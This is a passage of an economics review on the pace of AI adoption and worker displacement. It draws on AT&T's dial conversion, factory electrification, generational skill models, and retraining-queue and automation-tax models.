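The paper by Feigenbaum and Gross is mainly about AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and over half of its workers were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger had invented a mechanical switch that could do this, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the company did not convert its last manual exchange until 1978.

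AT&T took so long to adopt automatic switching because the rest of its business depended on the operators. It had capable managers and plenty of capital, had followed the technology closely for years, and made its own equipment. But the operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. To do without them, the company had to change its telephones, directories and accounts, and sometimes put up new buildings. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. They couldn't dial a name with only numbers, so AT&T printed letters next to the numbers on the dial. It also had to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented having to do the work themselves.

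Feigenbaum and Gross show in a small model why a firm can't always automate one task at a time. Each activity, such as billing, combines its own task with the switching of calls. Its running cost is

cost = 1 − (α/2)·m − β·s

where m is how many of the two tasks machines do, and α/2 is the saving from each. If machines do both tasks or people do both, s is 1; otherwise it is 0. The benefit of having the two tasks match is β.

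If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the activity costs 0.80 when people do everything. If the firm automates only the switching, it saves 0.15 but loses the 0.20 benefit of matching, so the cost rises to 0.85. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.50. Whenever β is larger than α/2, automating switching alone loses money, even if the machine is free. But automating everything requires an investment in every task, which may not pay until the technology improves or the market grows. A company that tries AI in one department and leaves the others unchanged could likewise be misled, because the trial might fail even though a full conversion would succeed.

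Employment records support the idea that AT&T changed much more than its switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross compared smaller cities before and after they switched to dial service. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics and managers. (A decade later, the former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found.)

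Some important technologies needed no such reorganisation. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics within their existing practice, so both spread quickly. If AI also spreads faster where it requires little reorganisation, banks would probably adopt it for detecting fraud, which fits into an existing process, sooner than hospitals would for deciding on treatment, which affects many other parts of their work. An average speed of diffusion for AI would hide this difference.

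### People who stand to lose

Some people resist a new technology because it threatens their income. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that political opposition can block an invention even if it succeeds in the market. Workers and owners whose skills or equipment would lose value may turn to guilds, regulators or legislators, and sometimes to violence. When English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in the 1810s, the government sent troops and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In Mokyr's account, the government's willingness to side with innovators helped Britain industrialise early. Opponents therefore don't always succeed, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might well overrule them again.

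The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott built barriers of this kind into a growth model. A firm in their model has to invest to move to a better technology, and obstacles such as restrictive licensing, bribes or the threat of strikes multiply the investment required. That investment gets cheaper as technology advances elsewhere. A country with high barriers therefore ends up growing as fast as other countries but stays poorer for as long as the barriers last, which is a level effect in the terms of the first section.

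That effect could be very large. In later work, Parente and Prescott considered industries in which an organised group controls the supply of labour for an existing method and uses this power to keep out a better one. They calculated that ending such monopolies could roughly triple a country's output without additional inputs. But they were trying to explain why poor countries are poor, and the figure can't simply be applied to lawyers or doctors in a rich country. Professional licences also protect patients and clients, so a rule that keeps AI out of a profession may serve the public, the profession or both.

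Organised opposition doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to automation at AT&T. Newspapers reported the job losses in city after city, and union representatives confronted the company's executives at congressional hearings. AT&T also needed regulators' approval to change its prices, but the regulators set prices partly by how much capital it had invested, which gave it a reason to buy machines. In Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, automation began in 1912 and finished in 1976 in Britain and 1991 in Australia.

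### Slow organisations or unfinished technology?

These delays support a forecast of slow growth from AI only if organisations caused them. If factory owners were instead waiting for motors that worked and power they could afford, better technology would have ended the wait.

The technology explains a good deal of the delay in electrification. According to Devine, toolmakers in 1901 still generally built machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive. Many factories also had to generate their own electricity. David and Wright report that the real price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917. According to horsepower figures collected by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, the capacity of motors running on purchased electricity rose from 1.7 million horsepower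 in 1909 to 21.8 million in 1929.

*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, also supports this case. Manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't, so adoption benefited at least the firms that chose it. The study links the delays to the need for better transmission of electricity and better access to finance, so owners without a power line or a loan were not delaying out of stubbornness.

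Owners who could get electricity also often had good reason to wait. David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace steam-powered factories that still worked. This is a friction because it made adoption more expensive, but it may matter less for AI. An insurance company, for example, can run AI on computers it already owns, without replacing its offices.

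AT&T's first three decades of delay had a similar cause. When the company tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no real savings or improvement in service. Machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. The next six decades of delay had more to do with the size of towns. Manual switching became unmanageable in large networks because n subscribers have n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In a small town, a few operators coped well and a machine saved little. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

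On this evidence, inertia accounted for less of the delay in adopting electricity and the dial telephone than popular accounts suggest. This supports the case for rapid transformation, because AI that is improving quickly and getting cheaper would avoid much of what slowed those technologies.

The best answer available to Narayanan and Kapoor is that technology matures through use. They describe innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop, in which developers find out what to fix only once people put a product to work. Both histories fit this description. AT&T learned to run automatic exchanges partly by running them, and toolmakers redesigned their machines as motors spread. If so, slow adoption helped keep the technology immature, and better AI research alone would not replace years of use. The answer is weaker if an AI developer can learn quickly from millions of users at once. Narayanan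 and Kapoor expect privacy rules and unwritten knowledge to keep much of the learning inside individual firms.

They also deny that their forecast depends on AI progress slowing down. They argue that many of the limits on what AI can achieve lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest. They concede that instant access to new products has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Cowen goes further and expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years.

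AI may be able to help redesign the organisations that use it, which electricity and the telephone could not do. History therefore gives little guidance on how much faster AI could spread. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself through its own research. Kapoor and colleagues have since begun to test for this ability by giving AI agents open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

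## The case that economies adjust as younger workers replace older ones

A firm that has reorganised around a new technology still needs people who can do the new jobs. If its current staff can learn them in a few months, the firm can expand quickly. If they can't, it has to wait until enough younger people have trained for the work. Economists who study generations think this difference helps explain why some technologies change the work people do within a decade or two, while others take forty years.

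Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, find that American workers of all ages moved into factory occupations after 1900. After 1980, older workers mostly stayed out of the occupations that relied on computers, and employment in those occupations grew as younger people entered. They attribute much of the difference to skill specificity, or how hard it is to use the skills from one occupation in another.

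### Skills that belong to one technology

Their work builds on a model from Chari and Hopenhayn's *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (1991). In the model, a vintage is a technology introduced at a particular date, and each vintage requires its own skills. People learn one vintage when young and use that experience later in life. A technology therefore reaches peak use some time after it appears, even if it was better than its rivals from the start.

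Some beginners still choose older vintages because they can work with plenty of experienced people there. A young programmer might sensibly join a bank that runs on forty-year-old software, since the senior staff know it well and will soon retire. But Chari and Hopenhayn find that when technology advances faster, skilled workers concentrate in newer vintages and diffusion speeds up. *Experience vs. obsolescence* (2014), a later extension of the model, finds that skill earns the highest return in young vintages, where it is scarcest, and that this premium shrinks as the vintage ages.

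### Factories after 1900, computers after 1980

Adão and colleagues compared the two waves of technology using American census records of men aged 16 to 64. They scored each occupation's exposure to the new technology. For the early wave, which included electricity and the assembly line, the score is the share of the occupation's workers who were in manufacturing in 1900, so millwrights and toolmakers score high. For the later wave, the score depends on how much the industries that employed the occupation in 1980 spent on information and communications technology. This measure is rough, since clergy and hairdressers score near the top along with schoolteachers and insurance adjusters.

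They then estimated how much faster employment grew in occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a common measure of spread). Converted to percentages, the estimates are:

| Workers | Manufacturing, after 20 years | Manufacturing, after 40 years | Computing, after 20 years | Computing, after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 21 | 4 | 10 |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 18 | 23 | 5 | 15 |
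| Aged 30 to 64 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 6 |

All the manufacturing estimates are statistically significant, but none of the 20-year computing estimates are, and neither is the 40-year computing estimate for older workers.

In the occupations most exposed to computing, relative pay rose quickly between 1980 and 1990, long before employment did, and gradually fell back towards its earlier level after 2000. The census did not collect income data before 1940, but other records show little change in the relative pay of manufacturing workers between 1900 and the late 1920s.

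Pay in computing rose before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted people who could use computers and couldn't find enough of them. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of institutions might say instead that employment grew late because firms were slow to adopt computers. But then employers would also have been slow to want these workers, and pay would not have jumped in the 1980s. The evidence on pay is less secure than the evidence on employment, however. When Adão and colleagues scored occupations by how much cognitive work they involved, relative pay kept rising for about thirty years.

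The comparison by age also needs care because it follows age groups, not individuals. Anyone aged 30 to 64 in 2019 was at most 25 in 1980, so the "older" group in 2019 contained hardly anyone who had been an established worker in 1980. Adão and colleagues therefore also followed men born in the same year from one census to the next. Changes common to all birth years explain 64 percent of the variation in how men moved into the most exposed occupations for manufacturing, but only 3 percent for computing, where the generations behaved very differently.

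Evidence from other countries is similar. In all 17 rich countries that Adão and colleagues examined, recent employment growth in computer-intensive occupations was stronger among younger workers. An earlier version of the research, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020), studied German regions that got broadband at different times because of the layout of the old telephone network. After broadband arrived, cognitive occupations gained young workers but showed no clear change among older ones. The number of trainees also grew faster in these occupations, which suggests that young Germans were deliberately acquiring the skills.

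### How different the new work was

Adão and colleagues think it unlikely that older Americans stayed away from computing simply because changing jobs had become harder. In 1900, moving into factory work often meant leaving the countryside for a city, with little insurance against failure. Computers also seemed to suit older people. In a 2012 German survey, older and younger people in similar occupations used computers and the internet about equally.

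Adão and colleagues looked instead at what the jobs involved. They describe each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and measure the distance between two occupations as

D = Σ x·ln(x/y)

where x and y are the shares of each kind of task in the two occupations. Suppose a job is 60 percent manual, 30 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive. Its distance from a job with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent is 0.04. Its distance from one with shares of 10, 30 and 60 percent is 0.90, more than twenty times as far.

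The occupations most exposed to computing in 1980 were further from the rest of the economy than those most exposed to manufacturing in 1900. Distance also seems to have held back employment growth. For occupations at an average distance, one standard deviation more exposure to computing was associated with about 13 percent more employment growth over four decades. For occupations one standard deviation further away, it was associated with only about 5 percent more, though the effect on pay was stronger. The employment difference is only weakly significant. Adão and colleagues also had to use 1970s task descriptions for both periods, so they assume that jobs that were unusually cognitive in 1980 were also unusually cognitive in 1900.

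### A model with two ways to adjust

To explain these patterns, Adão and colleagues built a model in which workers produce output in two ways, one with the new technology and one without it. Output follows the same kind of formula as in the surveying firm:

Y = ((A·H)^r + L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

H is the labour in the new kind of work, L is the labour in the old kind, and A is the productivity of the new technology. There are many types of skill, and a person's type determines how productive they are in each kind of work. Each person chooses the kind of work that pays them more.

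Incumbents, who were already working when the innovation arrived, can change jobs but not skills. If skill specificity is weak, many of them are almost as good at the new work as at the old, so a small rise in pay for the new work attracts them. If it is strong, even a large rise attracts few. Entrants choose their skills once, before they start work, considering the pay they expect over their whole careers.

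In percentage changes from the starting point, the model comes down to two equations:

employers' demand: x = (σ − 1)·a − σ·w

each generation's supply: x = η·w + ψ·q

Here x is employment in the new work relative to the old, a is the improvement in the technology and w is the change in relative pay. The elasticity η (eta) measures how readily people of any generation change jobs when pay changes, and strong skill specificity makes it low. The last term matters only for entrants. In it, q is the sum of the extra pay they expect in all future years, with distant years counting less, and ψ (psi) measures how strongly q affects their choice of skills. The name q comes from the theory of investment, in which firms buy more machines when the expected value of owning one rises, much as entrants here respond to the expected value of a skill.

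Adão and colleagues set σ at 3 and ψ at 0.4, discount future pay by 2 percent a year and assume that one worker in 36 leaves each year. If the new technology improves by 10 percent and η is zero, no incumbent moves, so relative employment doesn't change at first and relative pay jumps by 6.7 percent. If η is 3, enough incumbents move to raise relative employment by 10 percent immediately, and relative pay rises by only 3.3 percent.

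Entrants respond to this difference in pay. The premium is higher when incumbents can't move, which gives young people a stronger reason to train for the new work. When incumbents can move, the gap between the first entrants and the incumbents is about a third narrower. Relative employment eventually rises by 17 to 18 percent in both economies, but after ten years it has risen by about 9 percent where incumbents can't move and 13 percent where they can. Younger workers therefore respond more when skills are highly specific, but not enough to make up for the incumbents who stay where they are.

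The model reproduces the main features of the computing wave, including the early rise in pay, when η is zero, and those of the manufacturing wave when η is extremely high and nothing else changes. Adão and colleagues also tried cheaper training, shorter careers and easier substitution between the two kinds of work, but none of these could explain why older men moved into factories as readily as younger ones. However, η has to go from one extreme to the other to fit both waves, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that task distance accounts for the whole difference.

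### How long a generation takes

If no incumbent ever moves, and 2.5 percent of workers leave each year and are replaced by the same number of young people with the new skills, incumbents make up 0.975^t of the workforce after t years. Half the adjustment then takes about 28 years. Reaching 90 percent takes over 90 years, because a constant exit rate leaves a few incumbents working indefinitely. If everyone instead works for exactly 40 years, half the workforce has changed after 20 years and all of it after 40.

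The technology in the earlier example makes an economy 20 percent richer. If that gain arrives only as people with the right skills start work, annual turnover of 2.5 percent would add about half a percentage point to growth in the first year and less in each later year.

The adjustment can go faster if the first entrants respond more strongly than later ones. In the model, the fraction v of the remaining adjustment that happens each year satisfies

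(v − δ)(v + ρ) = ψδ/(σ + η)

where δ is the share of workers who leave each year and ρ is the discount rate. With the values that Adão and colleagues chose and η at zero, v is about 7 percent, so half the adjustment takes only 10 years. Pay is so high at the start that the first entrants shift towards the new work about two and a half times as strongly as entrants do in the long run.

This speed depends heavily on ψ, and the chosen value looks too high. Adão and colleagues took it from an experiment with American university students, in which expecting 1 percent higher relative earnings from a subject raised the odds of choosing it by about 0.4 percent. But q adds up extra pay over many years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a lasting 1 percent pay rise is counted fifty times, so a ψ of 0.4 makes entrants increase their supply by about 20 percent. If they responded only as strongly as the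 students did, the adjustment would be much smaller, half of it would take about 24 years, and the pay premium would hardly fall. Either version could be closer to what happened after 1980, since relative pay fell back after 2000 by one measure of exposure but kept rising by the other.

### What the slow shift costs

In the model, raising η from 0 to 3 cuts the welfare loss from slow adjustment by about a third. This loss is the difference between the actual gain from the innovation and the gain if the economy reached its long-run state immediately. Early generations bear most of it, because they consume less than people who start work after the adjustment. Adão and colleagues set the baseline loss equal to 1, so we can't tell from this result how large the loss is compared with the technology's benefits.

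The loss from slow adjustment may be small for a modest innovation. People who already do the new kind of work become more productive at once, whether or not anyone joins them. In Adão and colleagues' approximation, doubling the size of the innovation doubles its long-run benefit but quadruples the loss.

Suppose σ is 3 and half the workforce starts in each kind of work. Under the production formula, if the new technology improves by 10 percent and nobody switches between them, the economy gets 97 percent of the gain it would get if everyone could move freely. That share falls to 81 percent if the technology becomes twice as productive, and to 61 percent if it becomes ten times as productive. On these assumptions, slow generational turnover would matter little for the modest productivity gains that some economists expect from AI, but it could remove a large part of a transformative gain.

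The calculation assumes that people can readily replace one kind of output with the other, but in the surveying firm they couldn't. When σ is below one, improving an activity also reduces demand for workers in it, so workers need to leave that activity.

### The operators and the women who came after them

Adão and colleagues use census samples that contain only men, and they model technologies that increase demand for the workers who use them. Dial telephones instead replaced workers, almost all of them women. AT&T converted one city at a time to dial service, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare women in cities that converted early with women in cities that converted later or not at all.

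Individual women were hard to trace because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website, to find the same woman in two censuses ten years apart. They compared operators in cities of at most 100,000 people with neighbours who also had jobs and were similar in age, family and background.

Dial service made operators about 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job a decade later. The effect would have been larger if so many women hadn't left the job anyway. Dial service also made operators over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Younger operators were less likely to leave work, but the estimates for them are less certain. Operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected. In an official survey of 78 operators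 in two cities who had lost their jobs, 51 had work a year later, including 18 with the telephone company.

Women who reached working age after the change did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women with jobs hardly changed, though that estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. More young women became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well as operating, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. Women in their early twenties were more likely to find the office jobs, and teenagers were more likely to work in restaurants.

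Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They also saw no clear fall in wages and no sign that the young women had pushed other groups out of these jobs, so they think employers found new uses for the workers who had become available.

The operators' history supports the claim that new workers adapt more easily than established ones, but not the claim that adjustment must take a generation. Young women could learn to type or wait on tables quickly, so the labour market absorbed them almost at once. Older operators suffered lasting harm, but there were too few of them to slow the economy.

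Adjustment was harder when jobs were scarce. In cities where the Depression began most severely, employment among young women fell after dial service arrived. Across the cities studied, telephone operation made up only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, and other employers were hiring. If AI automated many occupations in the same few years, displaced workers and new entrants would have fewer alternatives.

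### Which wave AI resembles

Adão and colleagues leave open whether AI will be more like the factory innovations or more like computers. In a later article, *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), they say adjustment could be faster than it was for computers, because people may be able to use large language models with the skills they already have. But more advanced applications might need highly specific skills, in which case the transition would depend on new workers, widen the gap between generations and slow the gains in productivity.

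Even if AI is easy to use, many people may have to change occupation. An accountant can ask an AI system to prepare a tax return without learning to program. But if the system leaves less work for accountants and employers want more electricians, an accountant who switches must learn a very different set of skills. AI could therefore spread through offices as quickly as electric motors later spread through factories, while the people it displaces adjust as slowly as older workers did to computers.

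The model leaves out several things that could change the timing. It has no capital, so firms can't buy machines to do the new work. If they can buy AI workers, as rapid-transformation models assume, they don't have to wait for young people to train. The model also leaves out learning within firms, which Adão and colleagues say would replace the initial jump in employment with the familiar S-shaped curve. Everyone in the model always has a job, whereas many of the older operators became unemployed or left the labour force. Adding retraining for incumbents speeds up the adjustment, but the model takes the share who retrain as given and doesn't limit how many people training systems can handle.

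Entrants in the model also know what every skill will earn for the rest of their lives. That assumption may be tolerable for a single innovation followed by decades of adjustment, but it is harder to defend for AI, which may change again before a student finishes a degree. Someone who spends four years preparing for a job that AI then learns to do will enter the labour market with the same problem as an incumbent. Even students who choose well need employers to hire beginners, and AI could make employers less willing to do so.

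## The case that fast adoption overwhelms retraining and pushes workers out

In the model of Adão and colleagues, an older worker who can't do the new kind of work carries on with the old kind for lower pay. A worker whose job AI has taken over doesn't have that option. Levy Yeyati models what happens to these workers if firms adopt AI faster than the economy can retrain and rehire them. In his model, slow retraining and rehiring don't slow adoption, but when adoption is fast, some displaced workers wait years for another job, and others give up and leave the labour force.

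### The same automation in less than a third of the time

In the model, AI eventually automates 35 percent of all labour tasks, and firms have done a tenth of this at the start. Adoption then follows the logistic curve from the first section, so the share of the workforce that loses its job each year is

Φ = i·κ·a·(1 − a)

where i is 0.35, and a and κ are the adopted share and the speed, as before. The flow peaks halfway through, at i·κ/4.

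On the slower of the first section's two paths, where adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent (κ of 0.3), displacement peaks at 0.35 × 0.3/4, or 2.625 percent of the workforce a year. On the faster path, where the same rise takes 4.4 years (κ of 1), the peak is 8.75 percent. In a workforce of 170 million, roughly the size of America's, those peaks are about 4.5 million and 15 million people a year. Both paths eventually displace the same 31.5 percent of the workforce.

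The number of displaced people who succeed in moving to new work each year is

M = Z·(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of people still retraining or looking for work, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if nobody had to queue. Z is retraining capacity, which covers every route into new work, including on-the-job training for beginners. Levy Yeyati uses records from American training programmes to set ρ at 1.26 a year, which means the average person would take about nine and a half months without a queue. Nobody has measured Z, so he tries several values. His reference value is 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, equal to the peak flow on the slower path.

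At that capacity, if 1 percent of the workforce is in the queue, about 1 percent of the workforce finds new work each year, and the average wait is about a year. If 10 percent is in the queue, only 2.6 percent of the workforce finds new work each year because the system is almost at its limit, and the average wait is nearly four years.

As adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent, firms displace 28 percent of the workforce. The retraining system could place up to 38 percent of the workforce if this rise takes 14.6 years, but less than 12 percent if it takes 4.4 years. On the faster path, more than 16 percent of the workforce must therefore still be waiting, or have given up, when adoption reaches 90 percent.

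### Waiting or leaving

From time to time, a worker in the queue gets a chance to leave the labour force with some support, such as disability insurance or a pension. The worker compares this option with the value of waiting, which is what they expect to earn after retraining, discounted for the delay. The rate at which people leave is

μ = χ × (probability that leaving is worth more than waiting)

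where χ is how often the chance comes up, about once every three and a half years.

Faster adoption makes waiting for retraining less attractive because longer queues delay the new job. The new job also pays less, because retrained workers enter the receiving sector closer together and compete with one another. In the calibration, a 10 percent increase in the number of workers there lowers wages by about 6 percent. If enough people give up waiting, however, the receiving sector eventually has fewer workers under faster adoption than under slower adoption, and its wages end up higher.

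Levy Yeyati estimates how strongly people respond using American evidence from 2007 to 2011 on people who had been unemployed for at least six months. Each month, about 9.3 percent of them stopped looking for work. Ten additional weeks of unemployment benefits lowered that figure by half a percentage point. He guesses that a quarter of the people who kept looking because of the extra benefits would otherwise have left for good, but his results hardly change at 15 or 35 percent.

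On the slower path, 8.0 percent of displaced workers permanently leave the labour force, compared with 26.0 percent on the faster path. As a share of the whole workforce, these exits rise from 2.5 to 8.2 percent.

Levy Yeyati chose the parameters so that the 8.0 percent would match the exit rate in the January 2024 survey of displaced workers. He assumes that an AI transition lasting about 15 years would push people out no more often than recent layoffs have. If losing so many jobs at once pushed more people out even at the slower speed, both figures would be too low.

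### How large a gain would justify the speed

Fast adoption also brings the benefits sooner. In the calibration, the slower path delivers the gain about six years later on average. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates how much AI must raise productivity for the faster path to be worth its extra costs:

break-even gain = (extra loss from exits + extra loss from time out of work) / (extra benefit, per unit of gain, from having it sooner)

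For market output, the break-even gain is 12.0 percent, of which about 8.1 points come from exits and 3.8 from time out of work. For welfare, it is 7.2 percent, because people value their time when they aren't working. An experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours put this value at 58 percent of earnings. The welfare measure therefore includes only 42 percent of the loss from exits, but all of the loss from time out of work (0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 = 7.2).

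Both figures are total gains once adoption is complete, not annual growth rates. Levy Yeyati compares them with two estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which imply gains of about 4.1 and 9.4 percent over ten years. At the reference capacity, the higher estimate exceeds the break-even gain for welfare but not for output, and the lower one falls short of both. A gain of 20 percent, as in the first section's example, would exceed both. The argument for slowing down is therefore strongest if AI replaces many people without being much better or cheaper than they are. People who expect a rapid transformation can accept the model and still favour fast adoption.

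The capacity to retrain and place workers affects the result in an unexpected way:

| Capacity, percent of workforce a year | Break-even gain for welfare, percent | Break-even gain for output, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 2.63 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 1.31 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.66 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| 0.44 | 7.6 | 13.6 |

As retraining capacity shrinks, the extra harm from fast adoption at first grows, because fast adoption creates queues that slower adoption would have avoided. At a capacity of 1.31 percent, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave even on the slower path, compared with 45.3 percent on the faster one. With still less capacity, so many leave on either path that speed adds less harm. The lower thresholds at the bottom of the table therefore mean that slower adoption would keep fewer people in work, not that workers are better off. A government that slowed AI down but neglected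 retraining might achieve little.

### What a firm does to everyone else in the queue

Levy Yeyati finds that each person who joins the queue for retraining makes others wait longer. This is an externality (a cost that falls on people outside a decision), like the delay that drivers cause others, but don't take into account, when they join rush-hour traffic. At the peak of the slower path, an extra person in the queue adds only about 40 percent as much to the number of people finding work as the average person there. The other 60 percent of that person's progress comes at the expense of others in the queue.

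Displacing one more worker at that moment costs society the equivalent of 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years of this, and the effect on others in the queue for 1.29. Doubling capacity would cut the cost to others to 0.31 years, while halving capacity would raise it to 1.85. Five years after the peak, the total cost of displacing a worker has fallen from 2.51 years of earnings to 1.22. (All these figures are discounted to the start of the transition, so part of the fall is due to discounting.)

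Suppose a company can automate a job at the peak or wait five years, and automating early is worth one year of average earnings to it. If the company bears none of the costs to workers, it will automate at once. But waiting would have saved workers 1.29 years of earnings, so society loses overall. A severance payment covering the displaced worker's own loss would narrow the gap between what the company pays and what workers lose, but wouldn't close it, because people further back in the queue would still receive nothing.

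This calculation holds wages fixed in the sector that displaced workers move into and assumes that automating early is worth as much to society as to the company. If customers also gained from lower prices, the case for waiting would be weaker.

### Displaced workers who can't borrow

Automation can also be too fast even when there is no congestion. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study displaced workers who move slowly to other occupations. Their income drops at first and partly recovers later, but they can't borrow against that later income, so extra income early on is worth far more to them than the market interest rate implies.

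Suppose a displaced clerk would give up $130 next year for another $100 today. Postponing some automation might raise the clerk's income by $100 this year and lower it by $110 next year, which the clerk would accept. But the firm discounts its profits at the interest rate, say 4 percent, and has no reason to consider how badly the clerk needs money now. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms therefore automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

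They fit the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its long-run level. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to about 7 percent over a decade and then falls to roughly zero by year 25.

The tax benefits workers in the automated occupations as much as a permanent 0.80 percent rise in consumption would. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20 percent. The government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to match the tax's benefit to them. The overall gain is small and sensitive to how the model is set up. The estimate was 4 percent in an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022).

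The gain from slowing automation could be larger for AI. Beraja and Zorzi report that slowing automation helps more when displaced workers' pay falls behind faster than it did after 1980. Even on the slower of Levy Yeyati's two adoption paths, half of the remaining adoption takes only 8 years, and on the faster path it takes about two and a half years.

### Taxing a technology or slowing its progress

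Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also favour a temporary tax on automation, but mainly because people who have just lost income need money more than others do. Workers in their model leave disrupted jobs at a constant rate. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of affected workers in routine American jobs moved to other work each year, not counting turnover from older workers retiring and younger ones replacing them.

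For workers in the disrupted jobs, their formula for the best tax comes down to

tax rate = (W/m)·v·ε

W is the total pay of people still in those jobs, and m is spending on the technology that competes with them. The term v is how much more an extra dollar is worth to these workers than to the average person, and ε is the percentage by which their wages fall when use of the technology rises 1 percent. If W is four times m, v is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the tax is 8 percent. The full formula adds a similar term for everyone else, whose wages automation raises. As people leave the disrupted jobs, W shrinks and the tax falls towards zero.

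The best initial tax on automating routine jobs is between 7 and 16 percent, depending on how easily households can borrow and share risks. Without a tax, automation makes the disrupted workers 1 to 3 percent worse off and other workers 8 percent better off. The tax makes the disrupted workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off than they would be without it, and the others 1 to 2 points worse off. If households can save, the best policy holds automation back almost completely for four to five years, in effect announcing the technology before firms can use it, so that workers can build up savings and start looking for other jobs.

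These gains are larger than the ones Beraja and Zorzi find, partly because Lehr and Restrepo count redistribution as a benefit. Both studies use the same estimates of wages in routine jobs, so their agreement on a temporary tax isn't independent evidence for one.

Lehr and Restrepo do not recommend slower technical progress. If the technology had improved at half the speed, welfare would have fallen by 0.42 percent, even with no tax on automation. A small tax discourages only barely profitable uses and raises revenue that the government can share out. Slower progress makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue. Their results therefore support slowing the replacement of workers, but not pausing AI research.

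This seems to conflict with Levy Yeyati, who finds that a slower path can be better even though it raises no revenue. The results probably differ because Lehr and Restrepo's model assumes that a worker's chance of finding other work doesn't depend on how many others are looking, so faster displacement can't cause congestion. Levy Yeyati includes congestion but counts a dollar as equally valuable whoever receives it. A model that included congestion and also let a dollar's value depend on who receives it might support slower adoption more strongly than either does, but neither study shows how much more.

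To slow adoption, a tax has to raise the cost of automation itself. A tax on profits doesn't, because a company that keeps a fraction 1 − t of its profits still makes the most money by automating as much as it would without the tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), another model in which firms automate too much, makes this point and finds that a universal basic income doesn't change the incentive either.

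### Can training keep up?

Governments and employers could respond to the queues by training more people. Levy Yeyati tests this by letting training capacity grow 5 percent a year, which lowers the break-even gain for welfare only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. The faster path peaks after little more than two years. By then capacity has grown by about 12 percent, but it would have to more than triple to match the flow of displaced workers. If adoption accelerates further, rising from 10 to 90 percent in about 2.2 years, growing capacity raises the break-even gain from 11.0 to 12.2 percent, probably because the slower of the two paths leaves more time for the extra training places to open.

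Growth that continues at the same rate whatever happens is a weak test, however. A government that expects mass displacement could expand training before it begins, and the table shows that doubling capacity in advance cuts the break-even gain to 3.4 percent. The model can put a value on that preparation, but it can't predict whether governments will make it. For scale, the main American programme for displaced workers trained 37,119 of them in its 2024 programme year, although most people find work by other routes. (How well such training works is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

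AI could also do some of the training itself. An AI tutor that doubled the number of people the system could handle would have the same effect as any other doubling of capacity, so the model can be used to estimate the benefit of a given improvement. But capacity in the model doesn't depend on AI. If tutors improved as AI spread through the economy, capacity would grow fastest on the faster path, where the need is greatest, and fast adoption would do less harm than Levy Yeyati estimates. How much less depends on what delays workers. AI could make up for a shortage of instructors, but a displaced accountant who wants to become an electrician also needs supervised practice, a licence and an employer with a vacancy.

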